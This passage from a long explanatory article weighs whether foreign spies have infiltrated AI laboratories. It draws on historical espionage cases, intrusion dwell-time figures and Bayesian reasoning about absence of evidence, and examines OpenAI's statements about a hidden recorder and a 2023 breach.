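Finally, a rival can make the discovery independently, which the 2016 act also expressly permits. In January 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot published reports within days of each other on similar ways of training a model to reason, by letting it try problems and rewarding correct final answers. OpenAI had released o1 four months earlier without explaining in detail how it had trained it, so both companies knew that such training could work. DeepSeek may also have used distilled examples as training data, as the US agencies allege, but it could still have worked out the method itself.

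### Why a rival's progress does not identify its cause

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. If that is right, China's progress is weaker evidence of spying, because distillation already explains most of it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave distillation a smaller role in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He said it matters mainly for post-training, the later stage that refines particular skills, while a new flagship model depends more on computing power. On his account, better chips or rented overseas data centres could produce a sudden improvement without any theft.

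A Chinese developer's fast progress is, by itself, weak evidence of spying, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a spy is passing an American laboratory's secrets to the developer. Suppose also that the developer would have a 90% chance of improving quickly with the spy's help, and a 75% chance without it, thanks to its own researchers, open models and distillation. After seeing it improve quickly, that person should raise the estimate only to about 55%. A much larger increase would be justified only if fast progress were unlikely without a spy, and the record of the past few years suggests otherwise.

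Details can be much more informative than speed. If a rival's code contained an American laboratory's internal project names, or repeated an odd mistake that the laboratory had never published, theft would be hard to doubt. Investigators would still have to find out whether an employee, a hacker or a supplier had taken the material. Open release also makes one kind of theft risky, because a company that published stolen weights as its own would give their owner access to the evidence. Open release would not expose someone who had stolen a training method and applied it to a new model.

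Slow progress would not rule out a spy either, because an intelligence service might keep what it steals for its own use or give it to a military laboratory that publishes nothing.

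## How long spies and intruders have stayed hidden

The longer spies usually go undetected, the less reassuring it is that a laboratory has found none. Four famous spies went undetected for between eight and 21 years inside organisations that existed largely to keep or collect secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, gave the Soviet Union secrets from the British and American atomic bomb projects. Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Robert Hanssen at the FBI sold secrets to Moscow. Ana Montes, an analyst at the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), worked for Cuba.

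| Spy | Years active | First spying to arrest | What led to the arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | 1941–49 | about 8½ years | decrypted Soviet cables |
| Ames | 1985–94 | almost 9 years | a colleague's suspicion, then bank records |
| Montes | 1985–2001 | about 16 years | a colleague's suspicion, then a hunt for an unnamed Cuban agent |
| Hanssen | 1979–2001, with long gaps | about 21 years | a file bought from a Russian source |

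Hanssen began spying three years after he joined the FBI and was arrested 21 years later, two months before he had to retire, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003). He stopped for years at a time, so he was active for less than half of that period.

### The checks they passed

Fuchs had been a Communist activist in Germany, and MI5 had a report of it on file from 1934. MI5 cleared him anyway in 1941, when the bomb project badly needed physicists, and did not stop him from going to the United States in 1943. After he returned to Britain to work at Harwell, the nuclear research laboratory, some MI5 officers suspected him. MI5 checked his letters for several months but found nothing, at a time when he happened to be out of touch with Soviet intelligence.

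Ames passed two polygraph tests while he was spying, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994). A polygraph records bodily reactions to questions, such as changes in pulse and sweating. In 1986 Ames reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had tried to recruit him. He explained that he was about to move to Rome and worried that someone might try it there, and the examiner accepted this. In April 1991 he reacted to a question about hiding contacts with foreigners, but four days later he passed with a different examiner. The first 1991 examiner wrote in his notes that he was "not 100% convinced because of the money situation", but nobody had given him the results of a new background check, which the CIA finished on the day of his session with Ames.

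Because Ames passed the second test, the team looking for a traitor in the CIA became less suspicious of him, and that autumn they put their inquiry into him on hold.

Cuban intelligence had trained Montes to beat a polygraph before she joined the DIA, and she passed one in 1994. The FBI never required Hanssen to take one in his 25 years there. The bureau was careless about other controls too. The Los Angeles Times' *Report Details FBI's Security Failings and Missed Spy Signals* reports that an official commission found about 500 sensitive cases without proper restrictions on who could read them, and that the FBI had not followed a presidential order to collect financial disclosures from its staff.

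### The warnings that came to nothing

The CIA knew early that something was wrong. In 1985 and 1986 the Soviet Union caught one CIA source after another, and it eventually executed ten of those Ames had betrayed. By the end of 1985 CIA officers could see that Edward Lee Howard, a former employee who had also turned traitor, could not have known about all the lost cases. But they also considered whether broken codes, careless fieldwork or a break-in at the US embassy in Moscow could explain the losses. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, fed them false leads and even used sources it had already arrested to make it look as if those sources were still free.

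Ames earned less than $70,000 a year, but in 1989 he paid $540,000 in cash for a house. That November, a colleague who knew Ames's wife did not come from a rich family reported him. An investigator found no record of a mortgage, and in January 1990 the Treasury sent details of three large cash transactions. The investigator then left for a two-month training course. Nobody took over his work, and when he returned, his superiors gave him other leads to follow. When the CIA interviewed Ames's colleagues in 1991, one said he would not be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy. The security officer who assessed the interviews saw no sign of espionage in them.

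Knowing which suspect was guilty makes it easy to judge these investigators too harshly. In 1988 the same investigator had spent a year on another CIA officer who lived far beyond his salary, only to find that the money came from a spouse's inheritance. A related inquiry covered 90 employees and produced ten suspects, but its investigator complained that there were "so many problem personalities" that none stood out. Ames drank heavily and broke security rules, but according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the CIA's operations staff tolerated a lot of misconduct, so his did not mark him as a spy.

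The warnings about the other three also had innocent explanations. In 1946 Canadian police found Fuchs's name in the address book of a suspect in a Soviet spy ring, but scientists often know one another. In 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, reported that Hanssen's wife had found an unexplained $5,000 in a drawer, and a supervisor dismissed it, according to the Deseret News' *FBI faulted for not detecting spy earlier*. Two years later Hanssen broke into an FBI computer system and said he was demonstrating its weaknesses. Montes had a brother and a sister at the FBI, neither of whom knew what she was doing. A DIA colleague reported a gut feeling about her in 1996, but she admitted nothing when a security officer interviewed her, and he filed his notes.

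### What exposed them

Wartime Soviet cables, rather than monitoring by his employers, exposed Fuchs. American codebreakers could partly read the cables because the Soviets had reused encryption keys meant for a single use. By 1949 the cables had revealed a spy among the British scientists in the United States, and the details fitted Fuchs. MI5 could not use the secret decrypts in court, so it needed a confession, which an interrogator obtained in January 1950.

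The FBI spent years investigating the wrong man, a CIA officer, for Hanssen's spying. It then paid a former Russian intelligence officer about $7 million for a file on the spy, which included a recording of a voice that Hanssen's colleagues recognised as his. ClearanceJobs says that without the recording, the investigation might not have turned to Hanssen for a long time. In Montes's case, the security officer remembered his interview with her when he learned in 2000 that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in Washington.

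Ames is the exception, because investigators caught him mainly with the CIA's own records and his bank records, according to the Senate committee. In 1991 a joint CIA and FBI team listed 198 employees who had known about the lost cases and picked out 29 for closer attention. In 1992 the team obtained Ames's bank records and saw that many of his deposits matched the dates of his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. Most of this evidence had existed since 1986, so the CIA could have caught him years earlier by comparing the dates.

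### Intruders in computer networks

Security firms measure *dwell time*, the time between an intruder's entry and discovery. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's security firm Mandiant, gives a median of 14 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. The executive edition reports more than 500,000 hours of investigation but doesn't give the number of intrusions. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in the remaining 14%. According to an article reposted on longform.social, the median was 25 days when an outsider warned the victim and 9 days when the victim noticed first.

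The 14-day figure is a poor guide to espionage because many of the intruders it covers are criminals who must announce themselves to collect a ransom. In 44% of ransomware cases, the victim learned of the attack from the attacker. Spies have reason to stay quiet, and the median for espionage was 122 days. The median was the same for North Korea's fake job applicants, so half of those cases lasted about four months or more, even though the impostor was on the payroll.

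*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that espionage groups also prefer to hide in routers and other network devices, which typically cannot run the security software that companies install on laptops and servers. From such a device, an intruder can copy passwords and data as they pass through, without accessing a researcher's computer. Many intruders also use employees' credentials and the network's own administrative tools, so there may be no malicious program to find.

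Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor designed for such devices, lasted 393 days on average. Many companies keep their logs for only 90 days. If one of them discovered an intruder on day 393, it would have no logs from the first 303 days and could not easily tell how the intruder got in or what they took. It might also be unable to date the entry, so its estimate of how long the intruder had been there could be too short.

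### Why the known cases can mislead

All these durations come from spies and intruders who were discovered. Mandiant cannot yet count an intrusion that began in 2025 but won't be discovered until 2028, and nobody can count one that is never discovered. The published medians therefore underestimate how long intrusions last overall, though there is no way to tell by how much.

The public did not learn the names of some atomic spies for decades. The FBI identified Theodore Hall, a young Los Alamos physicist who had also given the Soviets the bomb's design, from the same cables that exposed Fuchs. He admitted nothing, prosecutors never charged him, and the public did not learn of him until the 1990s. Historians named another Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019. At least one person who passed on information about plutonium remains unidentified. Governments can also be slow to explain the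 cases they do announce. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's official study of the Montes case, *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005), was top secret when issued.

Treating famous cases like the four spies in the table as typical creates the opposite bias, making spies seem to last much longer than they probably do. People remember Ames and Hanssen because they lasted long enough to do enormous damage. Howard, by contrast, probably first met the KGB in January 1985, and a Soviet defector gave him away that August. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to Russia in 1994, lasted about two and a half years before the FBI arrested him. Trouble with a polygraph helped to expose him.

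Even if most spies are caught quickly, those in place at any given moment are disproportionately the ones who last. For example, if ten spies a year enter an organisation, and it catches nine of them after six months and the tenth after ten years, the average spy lasts less than a year and a half. Once spies have been arriving at that rate for ten years, about 4.5 short-term spies and ten long-term ones will be in place, so the long-term spies will make up 69% of the total. If they began arriving only four years ago, the share is 47%. The numbers are invented, but the effect is general, so a company that catches most spies quickly may still have one who has gone undetected for years.

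### How an AI laboratory differs

The most obvious difference is that intelligence agencies vet applicants for months and most companies do not. This may matter less than it seems, because the CIA, the FBI and the DIA all hired people who later betrayed them. Ames and Hanssen were not spies when they joined, and no background check could have revealed what they would later decide to do. Montes had already agreed to work for Cuba when she joined, but vetting did not reveal it. Weak vetting probably makes it easier for an intelligence service to place someone in a laboratory, but strong vetting would not have prevented most of the damage in these four cases.

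An AI laboratory is better placed to detect theft than the CIA was with Ames, because it keeps most of its secrets on computers that can record who opened which file. It can search those records years later if it has kept them. Ames carried documents out of CIA offices in bags, and many were copies that nobody kept track of. Google's logs, by contrast, had recorded Ding's uploads long before anyone searched for them. Logs would have been less use against Montes, who memorised documents at work and typed them up at home, because they would have shown only an analyst reading what her job required.

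Sudden wealth is a weaker clue at a laboratory than at the CIA, because a researcher with valuable shares in his employer could buy Ames's house without surprising anybody. A spy who leaves after two years has less time to steal, but he also has less time to make a mistake, and his colleagues have less time to get to know him. That matters because Ames was reported by a colleague who knew his family circumstances. A company can also dismiss someone on suspicion, whereas the FBI watched Ames for most of a year to gather evidence. Dismissal might end any theft without anyone learning whether the employee was a spy.

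Detection is harder at a laboratory for two further reasons. First, the CIA knew it had a traitor, even when it could not find him, because its sources kept disappearing. A laboratory still has its training method after someone steals a copy, and a rival's progress is weak evidence of theft. Second, information from the other side exposed Fuchs, Howard and Hanssen. No company reads a foreign service's cables or buys its files, so a laboratory depends on a government to do this and warn it. The US government may have little insight into Chinese intelligence. The *New York Times* reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the CIA's sources between 2010 and 2012.

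The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, looks closer to an AI laboratory because it had to hire scarce talent quickly and its spies were scientists whose work gave them access to the most valuable ideas. But the Soviet Union was then a wartime ally, several agencies shared responsibility for catching spies, and Fuchs and Hall spied out of political conviction. A service that wanted an AI researcher's help today might have to rely more on money, ambition or pressure on relatives, each of which leaves different traces. Nobody can count on another state repeating the Soviet mistake with encryption keys, either.

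AI laboratories have also not been prominent targets for very long. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and foreign services probably became much more interested in the industry after that. Someone who began spying at a laboratory soon afterwards would have been spying for about four years by late 2026. After four years of spying, all four spies in the table were still more than four years away from arrest.

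## What a lack of evidence does and does not show

A laboratory that searches for spies and finds none has some reason to worry less. How much less depends on how likely the search was to find a spy who was there. If the search had a good chance of success, finding nothing is evidence that there was no spy. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is close to right only when the search had hardly any chance of success. A short calculation shows where a given search lies between these extremes.

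### How finding nothing changes the estimate

The calculation takes two numbers. One is p, the probability before the search that a foreign service has infiltrated the laboratory. The other is d, the *detection probability*, the chance that an infiltration, if it existed, would by now have produced evidence known to the speaker. For simplicity, we first assume that there are no false alarms, so a search never turns up convincing evidence of a spy who doesn't exist.

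Suppose that foreign services have infiltrated 500 of 1,000 laboratories and that searches uncover half of all infiltrations. The searches expose the spies at 250 laboratories, miss the spies at another 250, and find nothing at the 500 that have none. Of the 750 laboratories where the searches find nothing, 250 have a spy. A manager at one of those 750 should therefore lower her estimate of the chance that her laboratory has been infiltrated from 50% to 33%.

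In symbols, a search can find nothing in two ways. Either nobody has infiltrated the laboratory, which has probability 1 − p, or someone has and the search missed it, which has probability p(1 − d). Together these come to 1 − p + p(1 − d) = 1 − pd. The probability of an infiltration after the search is the share of that total that comes from missed infiltrations:

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability after new evidence, applied to a search that found nothing. When p and d are both 0.5, it gives 0.25 / 0.75, the same one in three. The values of p and d in the table below are assumptions, since nobody has measured either for an AI laboratory.

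| Estimate before the search | After finding nothing, d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| p = 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

Finding nothing multiplies the odds of infiltration by 1 − d. Coxon's estimate of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. If a search that catches nine spies in ten finds nothing, those odds fall to 0.9 to 1, which is still a 47% chance. To lower the estimate to 10%, the search would have to be good enough to catch about 80 spies in 81.

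That applies only to new searches. When Coxon gave his 90% figure, he presumably knew that nobody had publicly exposed a Chinese spy at either company. Anyone who starts from his figure and then lowers it for that same reason is counting the same evidence twice.

The multiplier 1 − d doesn't depend on p, so people who disagree about the chance of infiltration can still agree on how much a search should move them. The philosopher Elliott Sober also separated the strength of the evidence from the starting estimate in a 2009 article on absence of evidence. In one of his examples, if finding a fossil halfway in form between two species is evidence that they share an ancestor, then failing to find one is evidence that they don't. But this evidence is very weak, because few animals leave fossils that anyone finds, so the failure is nearly as likely whether or not the species share an ancestor.

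### How likely the search was to succeed

In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, the statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) defended the title's slogan because medical researchers kept drawing firm conclusions from small trials. One trial compared a drug with another treatment for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but studied only 100. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective. With so few patients, they had only a 5% chance of a significant result even if one treatment was better by a worthwhile margin.

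By the usual statistical standard, such a trial also has about a 5% chance of a false alarm, meaning a significant result when the treatments are equally good. The trial was therefore about equally likely to find no difference whether or not one existed, so its failure to find one gave doctors almost no information. If f is the chance of a false alarm, the multiplier becomes (1 − d) / (1 − f), which equals 1 when d and f are the same.

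Other negative results deserve more weight. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* covers 43 null results from one year of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The evidence that a treatment had no effect was strong on average, but it varied widely and was generally stronger in larger trials.

Even a very large search can have a low detection probability. Veterinary authorities use the formula above to estimate whether a country is free of a disease. In *Combining information from surveys of several species*, Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues (2011) applied it to a fox tapeworm that nobody had ever found in Sweden, Finland or mainland Norway. Swedish inspectors had checked about 88,000 pigs over ten years. But the researchers estimated that an inspector had only about a 10% chance of noticing the damage in an infected pig's liver, and then a 20% chance of sending off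 a sample. The testers had a 40% chance of identifying that sample correctly. Together, these figures give a 0.8% chance of detecting the parasite in each infected pig. Since very few pigs would have the parasite even in an infected country, the pig inspections had less than a 1% chance of revealing it in any one year.

An AI laboratory's monitoring is a similar chain. Software has to flag a download, someone has to read the alert, and that person has to recognise the download as theft. Even if a company checks millions of log entries a day, d could still be tiny.

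Most of the useful Swedish evidence came from almost 3,000 foxes. Wahlström and colleagues started from a 50% chance that Sweden was free of the parasite and assumed that, if present, it would infect 1% of foxes. They estimated a 99% chance that Sweden was free of it at the end of 2009. The parasite was first found in Sweden in February 2011, the month they published. According to *A semi-automated magnetic capture probe based DNA extraction and real-time PCR method*, tests on 2,985 foxes then put the infection rate at about 0.1%, a tenth of what they had assumed. The parasite may have arrived after 2009, so the discovery doesn't prove the estimate wrong. But Wahlström and colleagues had calculated that assuming an infection rate of 0.05% instead of 1% would lower their estimate from 99% to 54%.

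A search that would almost certainly expose a large spy ring may miss a lone spy. If each spy independently has a 20% chance of getting caught, a search has an 89% chance of catching at least one spy out of ten, but only a 20% chance of catching one who works alone.

People also overestimate d when several safeguards can fail for the same reason. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with two flight recorders, each fitted with an underwater sound beacon. Ships listened for 31 days and heard nothing, so the searchers moved on to other areas. Stone, Keller and colleagues later combined all the failed searches into a new probability map, which guided searchers to the wreck in 2011 (*Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, 2014). It lay in an area the ships had already covered, and both beacons had probably failed. *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on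 the AF 447 Paper* (2014) adds that working beacons would very likely have led the ships to the wreck, and that a correct calculation after the silence would have allowed for the possibility that they had failed.

A company that reviews the same records three times and finds nothing can be too confident that there is no spy. If each review has a 50% chance of catching a spy and the reviews fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%. But if the spy has switched off the logging that all three reviews rely on, that chance is zero.

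The chance that a spy would have been discovered, d, also rises with time, but slowly. If a spy has a 10% chance of discovery each year, the probability that he goes undiscovered for three years is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73, so d is 0.27. Finding nothing by then would lower a 50% estimate that a spy is present only to 42%. It would take until the seventh year for d to pass 0.5.

This assumes that the spy was there from the start, but new spies can arrive. Wahlström and colleagues accounted for new arrivals in the same way, by adding a yearly risk that the parasite would enter the country. Suppose a laboratory starts with no spies, a foreign service has a 10% chance of infiltrating it each year, and the laboratory has a 10% chance each year of discovering an existing infiltration. After ten years without a discovery, the probability of infiltration is 50%, compared with 65% if the laboratory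 had not searched. The estimate rises because the service gets another chance each year, but searching and finding nothing slows the rise. If the yearly chance of discovery were 50%, the estimate would level off at about 11%.

### Estimating the starting probability from staff numbers

The formula doesn't help anyone choose p. One way to build it is to begin with q, the chance that any particular employee works for a foreign service. If a laboratory has n employees and their chances are independent, the probability that none of them is a spy is 1 − q multiplied by itself n times. The probability of at least one spy is therefore

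1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

At a company with 4,000 employees, p is 0.33 if q is one in 10,000 and 0.86 if q is one in 2,000. Most people would consider both rates very low, but a spy is fairly unlikely at the first and very likely at the second. For two companies of this size each to reach the 95% that Coxon's estimate implies, q would have to be about one in 1,350. A high estimate therefore does not require a belief in mass infiltration, but it does require a figure for q, which nobody has measured.

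Even a perfect investigation of one company could not rule out spies at others. According to the rule of three, as described in *Missing data as data*, when an event does not occur in n reports, a 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from zero to 3/n. If a company investigated all 4,000 of its employees flawlessly and found no spy, it would know that it had none, but the result would still be compatible with a rate of three in 4,000 across the industry. At that rate, another company of the same size would have a 95% chance of employing at least one spy.

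Employees' chances are probably not independent either. A service that recruits one employee can use that person to find others, while a service that leaves a company alone will have nobody there. Both effects make spies cluster. Suppose there is an even chance that a service targets a given laboratory, and that q is one in 1,000 if it does and zero if it does not. The average q is still one in 2,000, but p falls from 0.86 to 0.49.

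The staff estimate also counts a spy who works in the canteen the same as one who can read the best research secrets. If 200 of the 4,000 employees have that access and q is also one in 2,000 for them, the chance that at least one of the 200 is a spy is just under 10%. A service would probably try harder to recruit those 200, so their q may well be higher. The estimate also leaves out infiltration by malicious software.

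### Arguments from ignorance in both directions

Philosophers call it an argument from ignorance to conclude that there are no spies in the laboratories because nobody has shown that there are, or that there are spies because nobody has shown that there aren't. John Locke was apparently the first to use the name, according to Tuzet (2015). He was describing debaters who insist that an opponent either accept their proof or produce a better one. The Splice Today columnist's remark about suspending disbelief came close to this, because it leaves the doubter to prove a negative. He did offer other arguments too.

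Textbooks usually list the argument from ignorance as a fallacy. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) argued that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound, and that other arguments of the same form can be reasonable. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) contrasted "ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" with "this drug is safe, because no-one has found any side effects". The second argument can be strong if researchers have tested the drug properly.

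They also explained why the completeness of a source matters. If a railway timetable doesn't mention a station, the train almost certainly doesn't stop there, because a timetable is supposed to list every stop. If a colleague hasn't said that he will miss the staff picnic, that is good evidence that he will come, but only after people have replied to the invitation. "Nobody has shown that there are no spies" is a weak argument for the same reason. No source lists the laboratories without spies, so we would expect to lack this proof whether or not there were spies. "Nobody has found a spy" is a better argument, because people have looked for spies and sometimes find them.

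People seem to grasp part of this without training. In one experiment by Hahn and colleagues, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University used a scale from 0 to 10 to rate arguments on subjects such as privatising public transport. Arguments from a reliable source averaged 5.58, and those from an unreliable source averaged 3.21. The difference between positive and negative arguments was much smaller, with averages of 4.53 and 4.27.

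A more dangerous version treats a lack of evidence as a sign of spies. In February 1942 Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, told a congressional committee that the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He thought it meant they were waiting to strike together. The US government later detained about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens. In 1983 a federal commission reported that it knew of no documented espionage or sabotage by Japanese Americans or Japanese residents on the West Coast.

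Warren was right that plotters might avoid small attacks before a large one. But loyal people commit no sabotage either, so the absence of sabotage could not make a plot more likely. The same is true of AI laboratories. In the formula, d cannot be less than zero, so the multiplier 1 − d is never more than 1, and finding nothing can only lower the probability of infiltration or leave it unchanged. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) uses bear tracks to illustrate the case where the probability stays the same. Clean snow around a cabin is normally evidence that no bear has visited. If a friend who always covers up bear tracks is staying at the cabin, clean snow is no evidence either way. Similarly, if a spy would be so skilful that nobody could ever detect him, finding nothing is no evidence of whether he is there.

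Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a passage quoted on Econlib, argued more generally that a person's estimate before a search is a weighted average of the estimates they would hold after each possible result. If finding a spy would raise their estimate that a lab has been infiltrated, finding none must lower it, at least a little. If someone treats finding a spy as proof of infiltration and finding none as proof that the spies are skilful, no result could count against their claim, so a search can neither test nor support it.

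A search that finds nothing makes it less likely that a laboratory has a spy, but it makes any spy who remains much more likely to be a careful one. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a laboratory has a careless spy, a 25% chance that it has a careful one, and a 50% chance that it has none, and that a search would catch the careless spy nine times in ten but the careful one only once in ten. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a careless spy drops from 25% to about 3%, while the chance of a careful one rises from 25% to 30%. The total chance of a spy falls from 50% to about 33%.

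Sherlock Holmes reasons this way in "Silver Blaze", an example that Stephens also discusses. When a dog fails to bark at a visitor in the night, Holmes takes its silence as evidence that the visitor was an insider the dog knew rather than a stranger.

### Three meanings of "no evidence"

When someone at a laboratory says there is no evidence of spies, they may mean that a thorough search found none, that nobody has looked, or that nobody has published any. Only the first gives much reason to think spies are less likely. The statistician Simon Raper complained in *There's no evidence that …* (Statisticians React to the News, 2021) that British politicians used the phrase as if someone had looked properly, when that was not always so. He suggested asking what studies people had done to look for the evidence, and whether there was any evidence for the opposite. A company could answer the first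 question by naming the records it searched, how far back they went, and how often its investigators catch colleagues who pretend to steal files as a test.

No search can prove that a laboratory has no spies, so it helps to word the result carefully and to date it. European Union rules used to speak of countries "free" of scrapie, a disease of sheep and goats. The EU changed the term to "negligible risk" in 2013 because scrapie has a long incubation period and vets cannot diagnose it in a living animal, as *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia* explains. *Glycyrrhizic Acid Class Compounds in Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Therapy*, a 2026 review of a liquorice compound in cancer treatment, separates "not identified by our search" from measurements nobody has yet made, and gives a cut-off date for the search. Such a date would help readers of a laboratory's report too, because a search that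 found no spies in March does not cover someone who joined in June.

If nobody has looked, d is close to zero and the estimate should barely move, though an outside tip or a thief's own mistake can still expose him without a search. Google was partly in this position in December 2023, before it searched Ding's network history. The formula applies only when someone has searched and found nothing. The philosophers Eva and Hartmann point out that standard probability theory has no agreed rule for what a person should conclude from merely never having come across a good argument for something.

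The same statement can mean different things at different times. In June 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, used the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" about Iraq's suspected weapons of mass destruction. Stephens treats this as a comment on United Nations inspectors' failure to find any, but the inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. When Rumsfeld spoke, the lack of recent discoveries was therefore only weak evidence that Iraq had none. By March 2003 the inspectors had spent almost four months visiting suspected sites and had found no stockpiles, which was much stronger evidence. American-led investigators found none after the invasion either.

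When someone holds unpublished evidence, d differs from person to person. Suppose a laboratory's security team has a 50% chance of discovering a spy who exists, and the company publicizes one in five such discoveries. Then d is 0.5 for the security team but only 0.1 for a newspaper reader. If both start with a 50% estimate that there is a spy and neither hears of one, the security team should lower its estimate to 33% and the reader only to 47%. During the decades when the FBI knew about the atomic spy Theodore Hall and the public did not, a newspaper reader who thought "I would have heard of it" would have been wrong. That inference works only if the reader's sources would usually have reported such a case, a condition that *The epistemology of absence based inference* discusses as "epistemic coverage".

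Investigators often have good reasons to keep quiet. They may want to watch a suspect for longer, protect an informant or avoid spoiling a trial. So public silence is compatible with an active investigation, but it isn't evidence of one, because investigators would also be silent if there were nothing to investigate.

What an informed speaker leaves out can be more revealing. Hahn has studied how people are "damned by faint praise". A reference that mentions only a candidate's punctuality and politeness makes a reader think less of him, because the reader assumes the referee would have mentioned better qualities if there were any. OpenAI's statement about the hidden recorder left out research discussions, so a listener could reasonably become a little more worried about them, but only a little, since the company may have listed only what it had finished checking.

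## What companies say about infiltration, and who can check it

The value of a company's reassurance depends on its exact wording, what the company searched, and whether anyone else can check the result. OpenAI's statement about the hidden recorder is worth reading closely because prosecutors described the same events in much more detail six weeks later.

### OpenAI's statement about the recorder

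In mid-October 2026, after Alfozan's arrest, OpenAI wrote on X that "at this time" it had "no indications" of "this individual inappropriately accessing or exfiltrating" its model weights, source code or customer data. The FBI was still investigating, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI finds hidden recording device in office, employee arrested after FBI referral*.

"At this time" limits the claim to what OpenAI knew roughly two weeks after finding the device. "No indications" describes what its investigators had found, and OpenAI did not say which records they had searched. "This individual" covers only one man, so the statement doesn't contradict what happened in July, when researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the company's main code store.

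The word "inappropriately" matters because Alfozan was an engineer, and reading code may have been part of his job. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters investigation, cites five people who said that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, strictly controlled stores, and that the main store contains no model weights. Even so, an engineer could apparently have read a lot of code without doing anything the company would call inappropriate.

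The most important omission is conversations. A recording of someone explaining a new training method would not count as weights, source code or customer data.

The recorder's memory card does not establish what anyone overheard. The Los Angeles Times reported only that OpenAI recovered no files from it, though it is usually described as empty. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) states that OpenAI found the device's contents to be encrypted. If OpenAI could not decrypt the card, its failure to recover files does not show that there were none. The device may also have transmitted sound without saving it to the card. Prosecutors say Alfozan asked a chatbot about Wi-Fi and live listening.

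In November prosecutors said that many of the meetings recorded on Alfozan's laptop involved "what may be trade secrets". They also found AI-generated transcripts and said he had apparently uploaded at least some of the recordings to Dropbox, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). Alfozan denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. His indictment charges him with intercepting conversations, not with theft or espionage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). Combs (2026) reports in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* that Alfozan has since left custody.

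Even if all those allegations are true, OpenAI's October sentence could still be accurate. The company may not have known about the recordings, since investigators found them on a personal computer that an employer could not normally search. Anyone who took the sentence to mean that OpenAI had lost nothing important read more into it than the company claimed.

OpenAI was less cautious about its own success, saying its models had worked out where the device came from and which employee had planted it. In Cybernews' *OpenAI claims its AI busted a spying employee*, the security adviser Adam Pilton, who was also judging from outside, suggested that people had probably done the main work and that some companies might see the incident as a "marketing gift". In November the OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann told Reuters that the company's recent actions showed its security programme "doing its job",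 and finding the recorder is some evidence of that.

### The 2023 breach of OpenAI's messages

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The public learned of this in July 2024, when two people familiar with the incident described it to the *New York Times*. The Star carried the *Times* report as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

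Reuters later reported that the hacker had taken details about GPT-4. OpenAI released that model in March 2023 without publishing its size or how it was trained, so rivals would have been interested. OpenAI told Reuters that the hacker had accessed only Slack channels open to the whole company. This is not very reassuring, because some employees complained that OpenAI made too much sensitive research available to the whole company.

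OpenAI executives told employees about the breach at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024), they decided not to announce it publicly because the hacker had not stolen information about customers or partners. American states require companies to notify people whose personal data has been stolen, but companies had no similar general duty to announce the theft of their own research.

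OpenAI's executives did not tell the FBI either. Portfolio.hu's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024) reports that the executives believed the hacker had no links to a foreign government and therefore saw no threat to national security. None of these accounts explains how they reached that belief. Even security firms find such links hard to establish. The FBI could have compared the intrusion with others that OpenAI knew nothing about, which was the best available way to check the executives' belief.

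For about 15 months, OpenAI's employees knew of a breach that the public had no way of discovering. Insiders eventually told a journalist about it, though no law or auditor had forced them to disclose it.

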